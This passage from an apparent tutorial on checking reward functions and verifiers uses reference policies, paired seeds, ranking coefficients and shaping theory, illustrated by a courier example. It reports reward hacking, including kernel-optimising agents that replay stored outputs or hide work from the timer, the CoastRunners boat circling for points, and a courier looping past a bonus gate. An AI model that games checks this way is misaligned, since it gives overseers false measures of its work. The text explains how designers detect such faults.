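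*Harbor-Index* ran each task for up to 24 hours with three leading models, then set the time limit at 1.2 to 1.5 times what the fastest model had needed. Tasks that every model failed got a 3-hour limit. For those tasks, the models' running times don't show how long a solution takes, so the designer should check that the reference solution finishes comfortably within the limit.

A verifier that checks unstated details is harder to detect, because the author's own solution usually passes. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench in which the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests require a particular location, which the author knows. If the oracle passes and every capable agent fails, the designer has reason to suspect this fault, and can confirm it by asking someone else to write a solution from the instructions alone. The evaluation group METR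 found a similar fault in some of its own tasks. The instructions asked agents to reach a certain score but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks.

Such details can greatly change a result. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With the faults repaired and a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%.

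The oracle also won't reveal a mistake that it shares with the verifier. If the author stores the same wrong answer in both, the oracle passes and every correct answer earns 0. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) lists wrong reference answers among the reasons correct solutions earned no reward in a large collection of training tasks.

These faults are common even in well-known benchmarks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. A stable ranking is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for training, because a model that earns 0 for a correct solution learns to avoid that solution.

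Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks for computer-using agents had marked as failures, and judged 23 of them wrongly marked. In 16 of those the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. Auditors run into the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues tested 70 findings for *Veritas*, 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself fell short of full marks.

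### Scores above the oracle's

An agent can outscore its human reference by exploiting a fault in the reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Those players were trying to finish the race, so an agent that outscored them without finishing showed that the points didn't measure how well a player raced.

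An oracle's low score is not always a sign of a fault, since the oracle may have been pursuing another goal. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used ten text games from Machiavelli, a benchmark that labels each choice for harms such as killing, stealing and deception. Their oracle reads the true labels and tries to minimize one kind of harm. It earned 13.1% of the available points, barely more than a random agent's 12.0%, while an agent trained on points earned 29.7%. The oracle's lower score than the trained agent's is not an inversion, because the oracle wasn't trying to earn points.

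Each oracle covers only a narrow part of good conduct. The oracle that avoided killing did about 30% as much of it as the random agent, but total violations, averaged over the oracles for the different harms, were still 82% of the random agent's level. One likely reason is that the games often offer a milder harm as the alternative to a serious one, such as deceiving someone instead of killing them. If a reward is supposed to combine points with good conduct, none of these oracles should be expected to rank first.

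Exceeding a proven upper bound is much clearer evidence of a bug than beating a human score or a narrow oracle. With the original time penalty, no courier can earn more than 8 on a clear day or 4 on an icy one. If a courier earns 6 on an icy day, there is a bug, whatever its average. Averages are less reliable, because a greedy courier has an 11% chance of meeting ten clear days in a row and would then average 8, above the bound of 7.2 on its expected average.

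Physics supplies such a bound for kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the shortest possible running time for each of 235 problems:

T_limit = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

A kernel has to do the arithmetic and move the data. Even if it does both at once, it can't finish before the slower of the two. The score then compares the kernel's time, T_k, with this limit and with the time of a well-optimized baseline, T_b:

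S = (T_b − T_limit) / ((T_k − T_limit) + (T_b − T_limit))

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A time of 40 would score 1.25, which should be impossible. Lin and colleagues inspect both the kernel and the limit whenever a time falls below the limit.

Either one may be at fault. Some agents computed the right output during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports the same trick, which produced implausibly large speedups. Other agents moved the work to a part of the processor's schedule that the timer didn't cover. But the limit can also be wrong, because the software calculates it from only the size of the data, not the values. If the data contain a lot of repetition,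 a kernel might legitimately skip some of the work.

The limit won't catch every cheat, because a kernel that hides half its work from the timer may still finish between the baseline and the limit and look legitimate. The benchmark therefore also inspects the code, changes the inputs and checks for tampering with the timer. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for reward hacking.

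A kernel that passes those checks and beats the baseline is a real advance, because the baseline is just the best program found so far. Lin and colleagues expect to replace it as faster ones appear, after a person has reviewed each candidate. Stored solutions, scripted experts and skilled humans can be improved on too. To tell an advance from a fault, the designer can compare outcomes instead of scores. In the boat race, an agent that outscores the human players has improved on them if it finishes sooner than any of them, but not if it never finishes.

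Some verifiers can't reward a result that is better than the expected one, because they compare every result with one stored answer. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than the task's author had planned for, but the verifier marked the attempt as a failure. Whether the verifier was wrong depends on whose interests the reward is meant to serve, since an airline might prefer an agent that reports a loophole to one that uses it.

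## Running the comparison, reading the numbers and acting on a failure

Every courier return so far came from arithmetic, because the courier has only two kinds of day. Most environments are too complicated for that, so the designer has to run the reference policies and estimate their expected returns from the scores. Chance or the settings of the run can put two estimates in the wrong order.

### Settings to fix first

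The length of an episode can make a bad policy look better or worse. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, each step subtracts one point until the car reaches the top. A car that never gets there scores −200 with a cutoff of 200 steps and −10,000 with a cutoff of 10,000. Patterson and colleagues ran a learning algorithm with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter cutoffs made its average performance look better than it was and hid much of the variation between runs. Where each step adds points instead, as in the learned reward for Breakout, a long episode favours the idle policy. The check should use the same cutoff as the training, and the log should record how many episodes reached it.

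Discounting can reverse the order in which two policies rank. Suppose the courier's crash penalty is 12. Without a discount, the conservative courier earns 4 and the greedy one 3.8. If each later minute's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the conservative courier earns about 1.2 and the greedy one about 3.1, because the conservative courier waits six minutes for its 10 points. When the discount is only part of the learning algorithm, Patterson and colleagues recommend measuring performance without it. But the algorithm will still maximize the discounted return, so it helps to calculate both returns from the same log. If only the undiscounted returns are in the expected order, training will push the learner towards the wrong policy.

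All policies should also start from the same situations, equally often, because a courier that starts halfway to the customer will score well even if it drives badly.

The log should show each reward term separately, next to the total. *HARBOR* (2026), which describes a framework for agents that set up robot training, includes a test that the logged terms combine to give the environment's actual reward at every step. If they don't, the logged reward differs from the one the learner will receive. The log should also include real outcomes, such as deliveries, crashes and minutes of driving, taken from the simulator rather than calculated from the reward.

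### Giving every policy the same luck

If the greedy courier meets more ice than the oracle-like one, part of the gap between their scores is due to luck. The designer can remove that part by running both on the same days. A simulator can repeat the same days because its chance events come from a random-number generator, and a starting number called a seed fixes the generator's whole sequence.

Using the same seed does not always give the couriers the same weather. If the random courier chooses its road with a number from the generator that also decides the weather, it will meet different ice from the greedy courier on every later day. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate seeds for the agent and the environment.

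In longer tasks, two policies can also trigger different events, so the third random number might determine a network failure for one and a delay for the other. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) avoids this in a simulated back office where tool calls sometimes fail. Each random draw depends on the tool, the record involved and how many times the agent has already made that call. Two agents that make the same call therefore get the same draw, whatever else they did before.

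The benefit depends on how closely the two policies' returns rise and fall together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when both policies tend to do well on the same days. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) applies this to a simulated economy, comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income on 22 shared seeds. In one comparison, the basic income lowered the Gini index of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. Treating the 44 runs as independent gives a 95% interval from −0.097 to 0.018, so the effect could be zero. Pairing the same runs by seed narrows the interval to between −0.052 and −0.027.

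### How many episodes to run

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. A common rule is to trust a gap only if it exceeds two standard errors. If the true gap is d and the difference between the two policies has standard deviation s, the gap equals two standard errors after

n = (2s / d)²

episodes with each policy. Under the courier's first reward, the greedy courier earns 8 or −6, which gives a standard deviation of 14 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 5.6. The conservative courier always earns 4, so its standard deviation is zero. The oracle-like courier earns 8 or 4, for a standard deviation of 1.6.

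| Comparison | True gap | Standard deviation of the difference | Episodes with each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and conservative | 1.2 | 5.6 | 88 |
| Oracle-like and greedy, on separate days | 2.0 | 5.8 | 34 |
| Oracle-like and greedy, on the same days | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |

When the oracle-like and greedy couriers are run on the same days, their returns are equal if the road is clear, and the oracle-like courier's is 10 points higher if it is icy. This paired difference varies less than the difference between two separate samples, so about half as many episodes are enough. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed for the first comparison, because the conservative courier's return never changes.

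Pairing can even make the comparison noisier when one policy does well on the days when the other does badly. For example, one courier parks on clear days, earning 0, and uses the long road on icy days, earning 4. The difference between its reward and the greedy courier's has a standard deviation of 7.2 when both run on the same days, compared with 5.8 when they run on separate days.

The numbers in the table are minimums. With exactly n episodes, the measured gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, leaving the test inconclusive. Doubling the number of episodes raises the chance of a clear result to about 80%.

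The designer should report each gap between policies with an interval around the difference, rather than a separate interval for each policy. Patterson and colleagues note that separate intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison shows a clear difference. But pairing improves only the comparison. Sakib notes that testing every policy under the same random conditions makes the estimate of an average return worse for a given number of runs, since testing a hundred policies on one icy day doesn't show how they perform on clear days.

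### Rare events

Suppose the short road is icy on only 1% of days and a crash costs 1,000 points. The greedy courier's expected return is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−1,001) = −2.09, so it would do better to stay parked. But 37% of 100-day samples contain no crash, and in those the greedy courier averages 8.00. All 100 returns are identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width, which hides the risk of a crash. A sample with one crash averages −2.09, and a sample with two averages −12.18.

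Showing that this courier is worse than a parked one would take about 9,200 episodes under the two-standard-error rule. A statistical rule of thumb provides a quicker safeguard. If an event never happens in n episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 100 days without a crash, the crash rate could be as high as 3%, and the greedy courier's expected return could be as low as −22.

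A designer who controls the weather needs only two episodes. One clear day gives 8 and one icy day gives −1,001, so the average weighted by 99% and 1% is exactly −2.09. This works only if the designer has thought to include ice and knows how often it occurs.

Patterson and colleagues found the same problem with trained agents. On a small navigation task, about 5% of the runs of DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, went very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and one such sample gave an average that was much too high. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately for this task.

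Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. Patterson and colleagues consider it useful for combining scores across many environments but warn that it can hide an algorithm's failures. For the greedy courier on a road that is icy 20% of the time, the interquartile mean would typically be 8, because every crash would be discarded.

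### Rescaled scores

Raw returns mean little to someone who doesn't know the task. Patterson and colleagues recall a reviewer asking one of them to add a random player to a paper on the card game hearts, so that readers could judge the other scores. A common way to build in this comparison is to rescale each score so that the random policy gets 0 and the oracle-like one gets 1:

(J − J_random) / (J_oracle − J_random)

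The table applies this formula to the courier.

| Policy | Rescaled score, crash penalty 5 | Rescaled score, crash penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle-like | 1 | 1 |
| Conservative | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Greedy | 0.52 | −1.01 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | −0.74 | 0.31 |

With the repaired reward, the idle courier appears to be almost a third of the way to the best possible performance, although it delivers nothing. Its return is 0 under both rewards, but its rescaled score rose because the larger penalty lowered the random courier's return, which sets the bottom of the scale. If the designer puts the better of the two useless policies at zero instead, the idle courier scores 0, the conservative one 0.56 and the random one −0.45.

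Rescaling preserves the order as long as the oracle-like policy beats the random one. If it doesn't, the denominator is negative and the worst policies get the highest scores. A small denominator also magnifies any error in the estimates. It is therefore safer to check the order on the raw returns and use rescaled scores only to present the results.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

With many pairs, it helps to have one number for how well a reward agrees with the expected order. The 2025 paper by Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It applies Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, to a person's ranking of runs or policies and the ranking that the reward gives:

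σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. The courier's first reward gets six pairs right and four wrong, so its coefficient is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Raising the crash penalty to 11 turns one of the wrong pairs into a tie, and the coefficient becomes 3/√(9 × 10), or about 0.32.

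The coefficient gives every pair equal weight. With a crash penalty of 40, the only remaining inversion is random above idle, and the coefficient is 0.8. With a crash penalty of 100 and a deduction of 1.8 points per minute, the coefficient is also 0.8, but the inversion is idle above conservative. A learner that couldn't detect the ice would deliver every parcel under the first reward and stay parked under the second.

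A good overall figure can hide a poor result on one comparison. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer in *CriticHack*. Robometer is a model that uses camera footage to score how well a robot follows an instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of three. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but it outscored a run in which the robot opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The robot made little progress in most failures, and these were easy to recognize, which raised the overall figure.

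When Luo and colleagues trained the robot on Robometer's scores, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised successes without a clear change in wrong-drawer failures. Because the success rate improved in both cases, it would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. The designer should therefore count each kind of failure separately and, before any training, calculate the agreement for each kind.

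### When shaping leaves the order alone

Designers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, a practice called shaping. In potential-based shaping, they assign each situation a number Φ, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward at each step:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the step and s′ the one after it. When these additions are summed over a run, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. In a run that never ends, only the starting potential is left, and the new return is G − Φ(s₀). If all policies start from the same situations with the same probabilities, their average returns all change by the same amount, so their order and the coefficient stay the same.

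Muslimani and colleagues prove that this shared start is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose the greedy courier starts at a depot with a potential of 3 and the conservative one at a depot with a potential of 0. Shaping lowers the greedy courier's return from 5.2 to 2.2, below the conservative courier's 4, even though both drive as before.

The proof covers runs that never end. If an episode stops after T steps, the return also includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T), so the order of the policies is guaranteed to stay the same only if this term is equal for every run. Setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end achieves this, but a time limit can end a run in any state.

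Likewise, adding a constant to each step's reward is harmless only when all runs have the same length. One extra point per minute would cancel the courier's one-point penalty for each minute, so the conservative courier would score 10 and the greedy one 7.

### Does the coefficient help designers?

The 11 practitioners in the 2025 study worked with Hungry-Thirsty, a grid of 16 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. In each round, participants chose which of two reward functions better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They could watch the runs as video clips.

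Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. Their average workload rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficients and 1.83 with the plot. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured time excluded the time needed to make the ranking.

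The study tested the coefficient under favourable conditions. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which also determined which reward counted as better. A real expert would make some mistakes, and the coefficient would reflect them.

Muslimani and colleagues also tested how many runs are needed. They used random sets of 12 runs to calculate coefficients for 54 reward functions, then compared these with coefficients from 1,200 runs. The correlation averaged 0.83 with 12 runs, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Each set included poor, middling and good runs, so 12 runs of similar quality would probably give a lower correlation.

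In the 2026 follow-up on Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues found that tuning was still hard work. Participants who saw the coefficient adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and the others 50 times. The researchers therefore trained a reward directly to agree with the expert. The coefficient itself doesn't suit this, because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and is flat everywhere else, so it gives a learning algorithm no direction. Their substitute, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

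y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the expert preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and tanh is a smooth curve from −1 to 1. A larger α makes the curve steeper and the result closer to the true coefficient.

Soft-TAC learned rewards from 148 pairs provided by one person. Agents trained on those rewards landed on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for the usual training method. The difference could be chance, and agents trained on the game's own reward always landed on the pad. The gain was clearest in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers trained rewards to favour fast laps. Agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with the usual method and 276.0 with the default reward.

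### Finding the cause of an inversion

An inversion can come from the reward, the policy's code, the environment or the expected order. If the interval around the difference includes zero, the designer should first run more episodes. If the inversion persists, four questions help to find its cause:

1. Did the policy do what its description promises? If the "greedy" courier sometimes takes the long road, its script has a bug.
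2. Did the environment respond correctly? If a courier on the clear short road arrives after 6 minutes instead of 2, the simulator is wrong.
3. Does the logged return match a calculation by hand? A clear-day delivery by the short road should earn 8. If the log shows 9, the code doesn't compute the reward that the designer wrote.
4. Does someone else agree with the expected order? The designer can show a colleague the outcomes of both policies, without names or scores, and ask which is better.

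If the answer to all four questions is yes, the reward is badly designed, and looking at each term separately shows where. In the courier's first reward, only the time term puts the greedy courier ahead of the conservative one, so the designer has to reduce the time penalty or make one of the other terms larger.

The second half of *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) gives a good example of tracing a fault to its source. The reward depends on written rules about which changes an agent may make to a user's data. The paper recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through these rules before training, to check whether they block any change the task requires. In five tasks, this test found that the rules blocked legitimate changes, and it identified the rule responsible each time. The researchers nevertheless trained with the rules unchanged. Of the 71 successful training runs that the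 rules marked as violations, 26 were marked because the rules blocked legitimate changes in this way.

After any repair, the designer should rerun every pair, because a change that fixes one inversion can cause another, as the 5-point penalty for using the short road did.

If the colleague disagrees with the expected order, the designer may change it, but should keep a record of the original order and the reason for the change. The scores have now influenced the order, so that pair is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right.

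### Tuning until the order comes right

Changing the reward until every pair passes weakens the evidence in a similar way. Booth and colleagues studied the closely related problem of designers tuning a reward until an agent trained on it does well. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

Their experiments used Hungry-Thirsty, with rewards that assign points to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger. They then changed the discount or the learning rate, which sets how much the agent adjusts after each step, and ranked the rewards again. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A similar test on 107 rewards with four learning algorithms gave correlations between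 −0.08 and 0.25. How well a reward worked in one setup therefore did little to predict how well it would work in another.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts up to an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Twenty-five submitted a final reward that was correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 of those rewards were also correct with the two in opposite corners.

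Many experts also abandoned better rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them discarded a reward that, with one algorithm, kept agents free of hunger for about 138,000 training steps, and submitted a reward that did so for only about 1,000. The study covers one small task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

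Scripted reference policies remove the learning algorithm from the test, but a designer can still fit the reward too closely to the policies. Suppose the courier's designer raises the crash penalty one point at a time and stops at 52, the first value that orders all ten pairs correctly and gives a coefficient of 1. If the share of icy days then drops to 5%, the greedy courier earns 4.95, all four original inversions return, and the coefficient falls back to 0.2. Even with ice on 20% of days, the idle courier beats the random one by only 0.07 points. Confirming that gap would take nearly 190,000 episodes.

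The danger grows with the number of weights. Lunar Lander's reward has eight, and the practitioners in the 2026 study saw 15 pairs of clips. If the preferred clip in each pair had been chosen by coin toss, some choice of weights would still satisfy all 15 pairs about 60% of the time. This follows from a standard result in geometry, provided that the weights can be positive or negative and the pairs have no special pattern. After enough tuning, a perfect score on those pairs would therefore be weak evidence that the reward captures what the expert wants.

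The designer can avoid this problem by setting some pairs aside at the start, tuning the reward on the others, and looking at the held-back pairs only after tuning. If the preferences were random coin tosses, the tuned reward would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all of five held-back pairs right.

Holding back whole policies is better than holding back single pairs. If the tuning puts oracle-like above conservative and conservative above idle, oracle-like must rank above idle, so testing that pair adds nothing. The final test should also use new seeds, as Patterson and colleagues recommend after any tuning, because the designer may have chosen a reward that did well on the old ones only by chance.

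Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, kept their test data separate in this way. They learned rewards from preferences between imagined runs, then calculated the coefficient on 500 real runs that were not used for learning and all began in the same situation.

A held-back policy can be useful even if it performs badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that corrects a faulty reward by asking people to compare behaviours, some of them produced by a reference policy. Replacing a sensible reference policy with an untrained, randomly initialized one made little difference to the results, which depended on whether the policy covered the relevant situations and actions. For the courier, a useful held-back policy might mix the two roads or drive in weather that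 didn't occur in the first five policies' runs.

If the reward fails on a held-back policy and the designer changes the reward in response, that policy has become part of the tuning, so the next test needs a new held-back policy.

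## Flaws that the usual reference policies miss

A reward function can rank all the reference policies correctly and still give its highest return to a behaviour that none of them shows. Suppose the courier's designer keeps the repaired reward, with its penalty of 100 for a crash, and adds a bonus of 2 each time the courier drives past the depot gate, to encourage it to set out. The oracle-like, conservative and greedy couriers pass the gate once a day, the random one passes it on two days out of three, and the idle one never does. In the expected order, the five returns are 9.2, 6, 0, −1.93 and −11.8, so all ten pairs are still ranked correctly.

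Now suppose a street loops around the depot and back to the gate, a lap takes one minute, and the day ends after 30 minutes. On each lap, a circling courier gains 2 points at the gate and loses 1 for the minute of driving. By the end of the day it has earned 30 × (2 − 1) = 30 points without delivering the parcel, more than three times as much as the oracle-like courier.

The five policies would have revealed the flaw to the designer if the bonus had been larger. If passing the gate earns b points, the random courier outscores the idle one when b is above 4.9. But circling earns 30(b − 1) and the oracle-like courier earns 7.2 + b, so circling earns more once b is above about 1.28. Any bonus between about 1.28 and 4.9 therefore passes the check and gives a learner the most reward for driving in circles.

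### Hints that a loop can't exploit

The designer can keep the hint as potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a potential instead of a fixed bonus. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that shaping of this form never changes which policy is best. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other change guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment. The paper also traces some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to hints that did not have this form.

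For the courier, the potential could be 0 on the depot side of the gate and 2 beyond it. Driving out still earns 2 points, but the courier loses them when it loops back to the depot side. Every lap starts and ends in the same place, so the changes in potential add up to zero, as *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows for any cycle. A day of circling now earns −30, below even the greedy courier's −13.8. This ranking breaks the designer's rule that crashes matter most, but it gives no learner a reason to circle.

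The potential must also return to zero when the day ends, whether in a delivery, a crash or a timeout. Otherwise a courier could drive out, stop just beyond the gate and keep the 2 points. After losing 1 point for the minute, it would finish the day with 1 point, more than the idle courier, despite achieving no more.

Paying the original bonus only once a day has the same weakness. Circling would then earn 2 − 30 = −28, but stopping beyond the gate would still earn 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that a one-time milestone bonus prevents accumulation but can still change which runs rank higher.

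When rewards are discounted, proper shaping can look faulty in the log. If every state has a potential of −10 until the episode ends and the discount factor is 0.9, standing still for one step adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point, which looks like a reward for doing nothing. But the last step adds 10 points when the potential returns to zero, and the discounted shaping total is exactly 10 however long the episode lasts. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore cautions against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward.

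### Why agreement on a short list proves little

Shaping protects the designer from badly built hints, but any other term can have a fault that the reference policies don't reveal. Skalse and colleagues explain why in general. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the learner receives. Their definitions all refer to a particular set of policies:

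- Two rewards are hackable if the set contains a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders, and unhackable if it doesn't. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement.
- A reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same return under it.
- Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the set identically, ties included.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives 1 point for each room cleaned, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. The robot has eight deterministic policies, since it can clean or skip each room, and a designer who ran all eight would find no pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. But suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another tosses a coin and cleans only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The first has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0.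 The second averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems that generalize this contrast. For any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. If the true reward is non-trivial, no such proxy exists over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random. Any non-trivial proxy whose ranking of these policies differs from the true one, even by creating one tie, reverses the order of some pair.

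The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and follow one of two plans for the whole episode. Suppose the true and proxy rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. They must then share a best policy and a worst policy. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ, and the worst one otherwise, can reach any return between the two extremes. For any other policy, the mixture matches its true return at some λ = α and its proxy return at some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. This contradicts the assumption, so α must equal β for every policy, and both rewards put all the policies in the same order.

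The gate bonus fails this test even if nobody circles. With or without the bonus, the oracle-like courier is the best of the five reference policies and the greedy one is the worst. Without the bonus, a courier that mixes these two policies must be oracle-like on 65.7% of days and greedy on the rest to match the idle courier's return of 0. With the bonus, it needs to be oracle-like on only 56.2% of days. A courier that is oracle-like on 61% of days earns about −1 without the bonus and +1 with it. It therefore ranks above the idle courier only when the bonus is included, although it crashes on 7.8% of days.

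Most learners choose afresh at every step instead of tossing one coin at the start. In a corridor, an agent that tosses once picks a direction and keeps walking, while one that tosses at every step wanders back and forth. For policies that choose at every step, the proof uses the discounted counts from the two-room example, which determine each policy's return under a given reward. The counts of all stochastic policies fill a solid region. Inside that region, unlike in a finite set, a policy can change slightly in any direction, so unless both rewards increase in the same direction, some small change raises one return and lowers the other.

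Leaving out bad policies does not avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small the distance, and for nearly deterministic policies.

A short list of reference policies covers only a few behaviours, so many faulty rewards can pass it. Without the gate bonus, the two closest returns in the courier example are those of the oracle-like and conservative couriers, which differ by 3.2 points. Any fault that moves each of the five returns by less than 1.6 points therefore leaves their order unchanged, however much it changes the returns of other policies.

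The theorem doesn't show that a learner will find the reversed pair, or that the pair matters. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because a tiny reversal counts as much as a disastrous one. They are also less worried by complex behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return, since a learner that maximizes the proxy is unlikely to discover them. But the theorem gives designers a reason to ask which policies a safety claim covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, for example, proves under strong assumptions that its corrected reward becomes unhackable, but only relative to the trained policy and the reference policy.

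### Near-misses and deleted terms

No list can cover every policy, so it helps to include near-misses, which are good solutions with one necessary part removed or corrupted so that they should fail. For example, a courier could choose the right road each morning, reach the customer's address and leave without handing over the parcel. If the code gives +10 for reaching the address, this courier earns as much as the oracle-like one. The five reference policies can't reveal the mistake, because every one of them that reaches the address also delivers.

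The opposite control to a near-miss is an equivalent, a correct solution that differs from the reference in some harmless way and should pass. A designer who tests only near-misses may tighten the reward until it also rejects correct solutions.

Designers can also test the set of policies by deleting one term from the reward, running the comparison again, and checking whether any policy changes rank. This is similar to mutation testing, in which software engineers break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. The table shows the result for the courier's reward with the original gate bonus.

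| Deleted term | Oracle-like | Conservative | Idle | Random | Greedy | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 6 | 0 | −1.93 | −11.8 | |
| Delivery | −0.8 | −4 | 0 | −7.93 | −19.8 | Idle moves to the top |
| Time | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.67 | −10 | Random passes idle, and the top two tie |
| Crash | 9.2 | 6 | 0 | 4.73 | 8.2 | Greedy moves from last to second |
| Gate bonus | 7.2 | 4 | 0 | −3.27 | −13.8 | None |

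The five policies would expose a programming error that removed the delivery, time or crash term. Removing the gate bonus doesn't change their ranking, so they can't be relied on to detect a fault in that term. The designer would learn this even without having thought of circling, and could then drop the bonus or add a policy that passes the gate many times.

Deleting a term is a crude test, because a set of reference policies that reveals a missing term can still fail to reveal a wrong weight. For instance, the five couriers rank in the same order when the crash penalty is 80 instead of 100.

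For a verifier that returns only pass or fail, the designer deletes one check at a time and sees whether any verdict changes. If none does, the set needs a near-miss that violates the requirement behind that check. Deleting checks can't reveal requirements that the verifier never checked, so to find those the designer has to build near-misses from the task itself.

### The Veritas audit

Zhang and colleagues applied these tests to published benchmarks in November 2026. Their system, Veritas, uses a language-model agent to write verifiers, and they wanted to score its verdicts against the official ones. They first had to find out which official verdicts were reliable, so they built "candidates", attempts whose correctness they knew or could determine.

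In τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, the reference solution is a list of actions. Zhang and colleagues made near-misses by removing one action or changing one value to a neighbouring one, and made equivalent solutions by adding something harmless, such as an extra look-up. In Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, a set of scientific tasks, the reference is a script. They tried running the whole script, running nothing, running only the first three quarters of the script, and running it without the last line that had any effect. They also corrupted the output files of the full run, for example by raising a number by 10%, deleting a record or reversing a comparison in the code.

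They then set five conditions, which they call gates:

1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out a verifier that always gives the same verdict.
3. If the researchers delete one check from the verifier, at least one candidate exposes the deletion.
4. A person examines every candidate whose verdict differs from the intended one and decides whether the candidate or the verifier is at fault.
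5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

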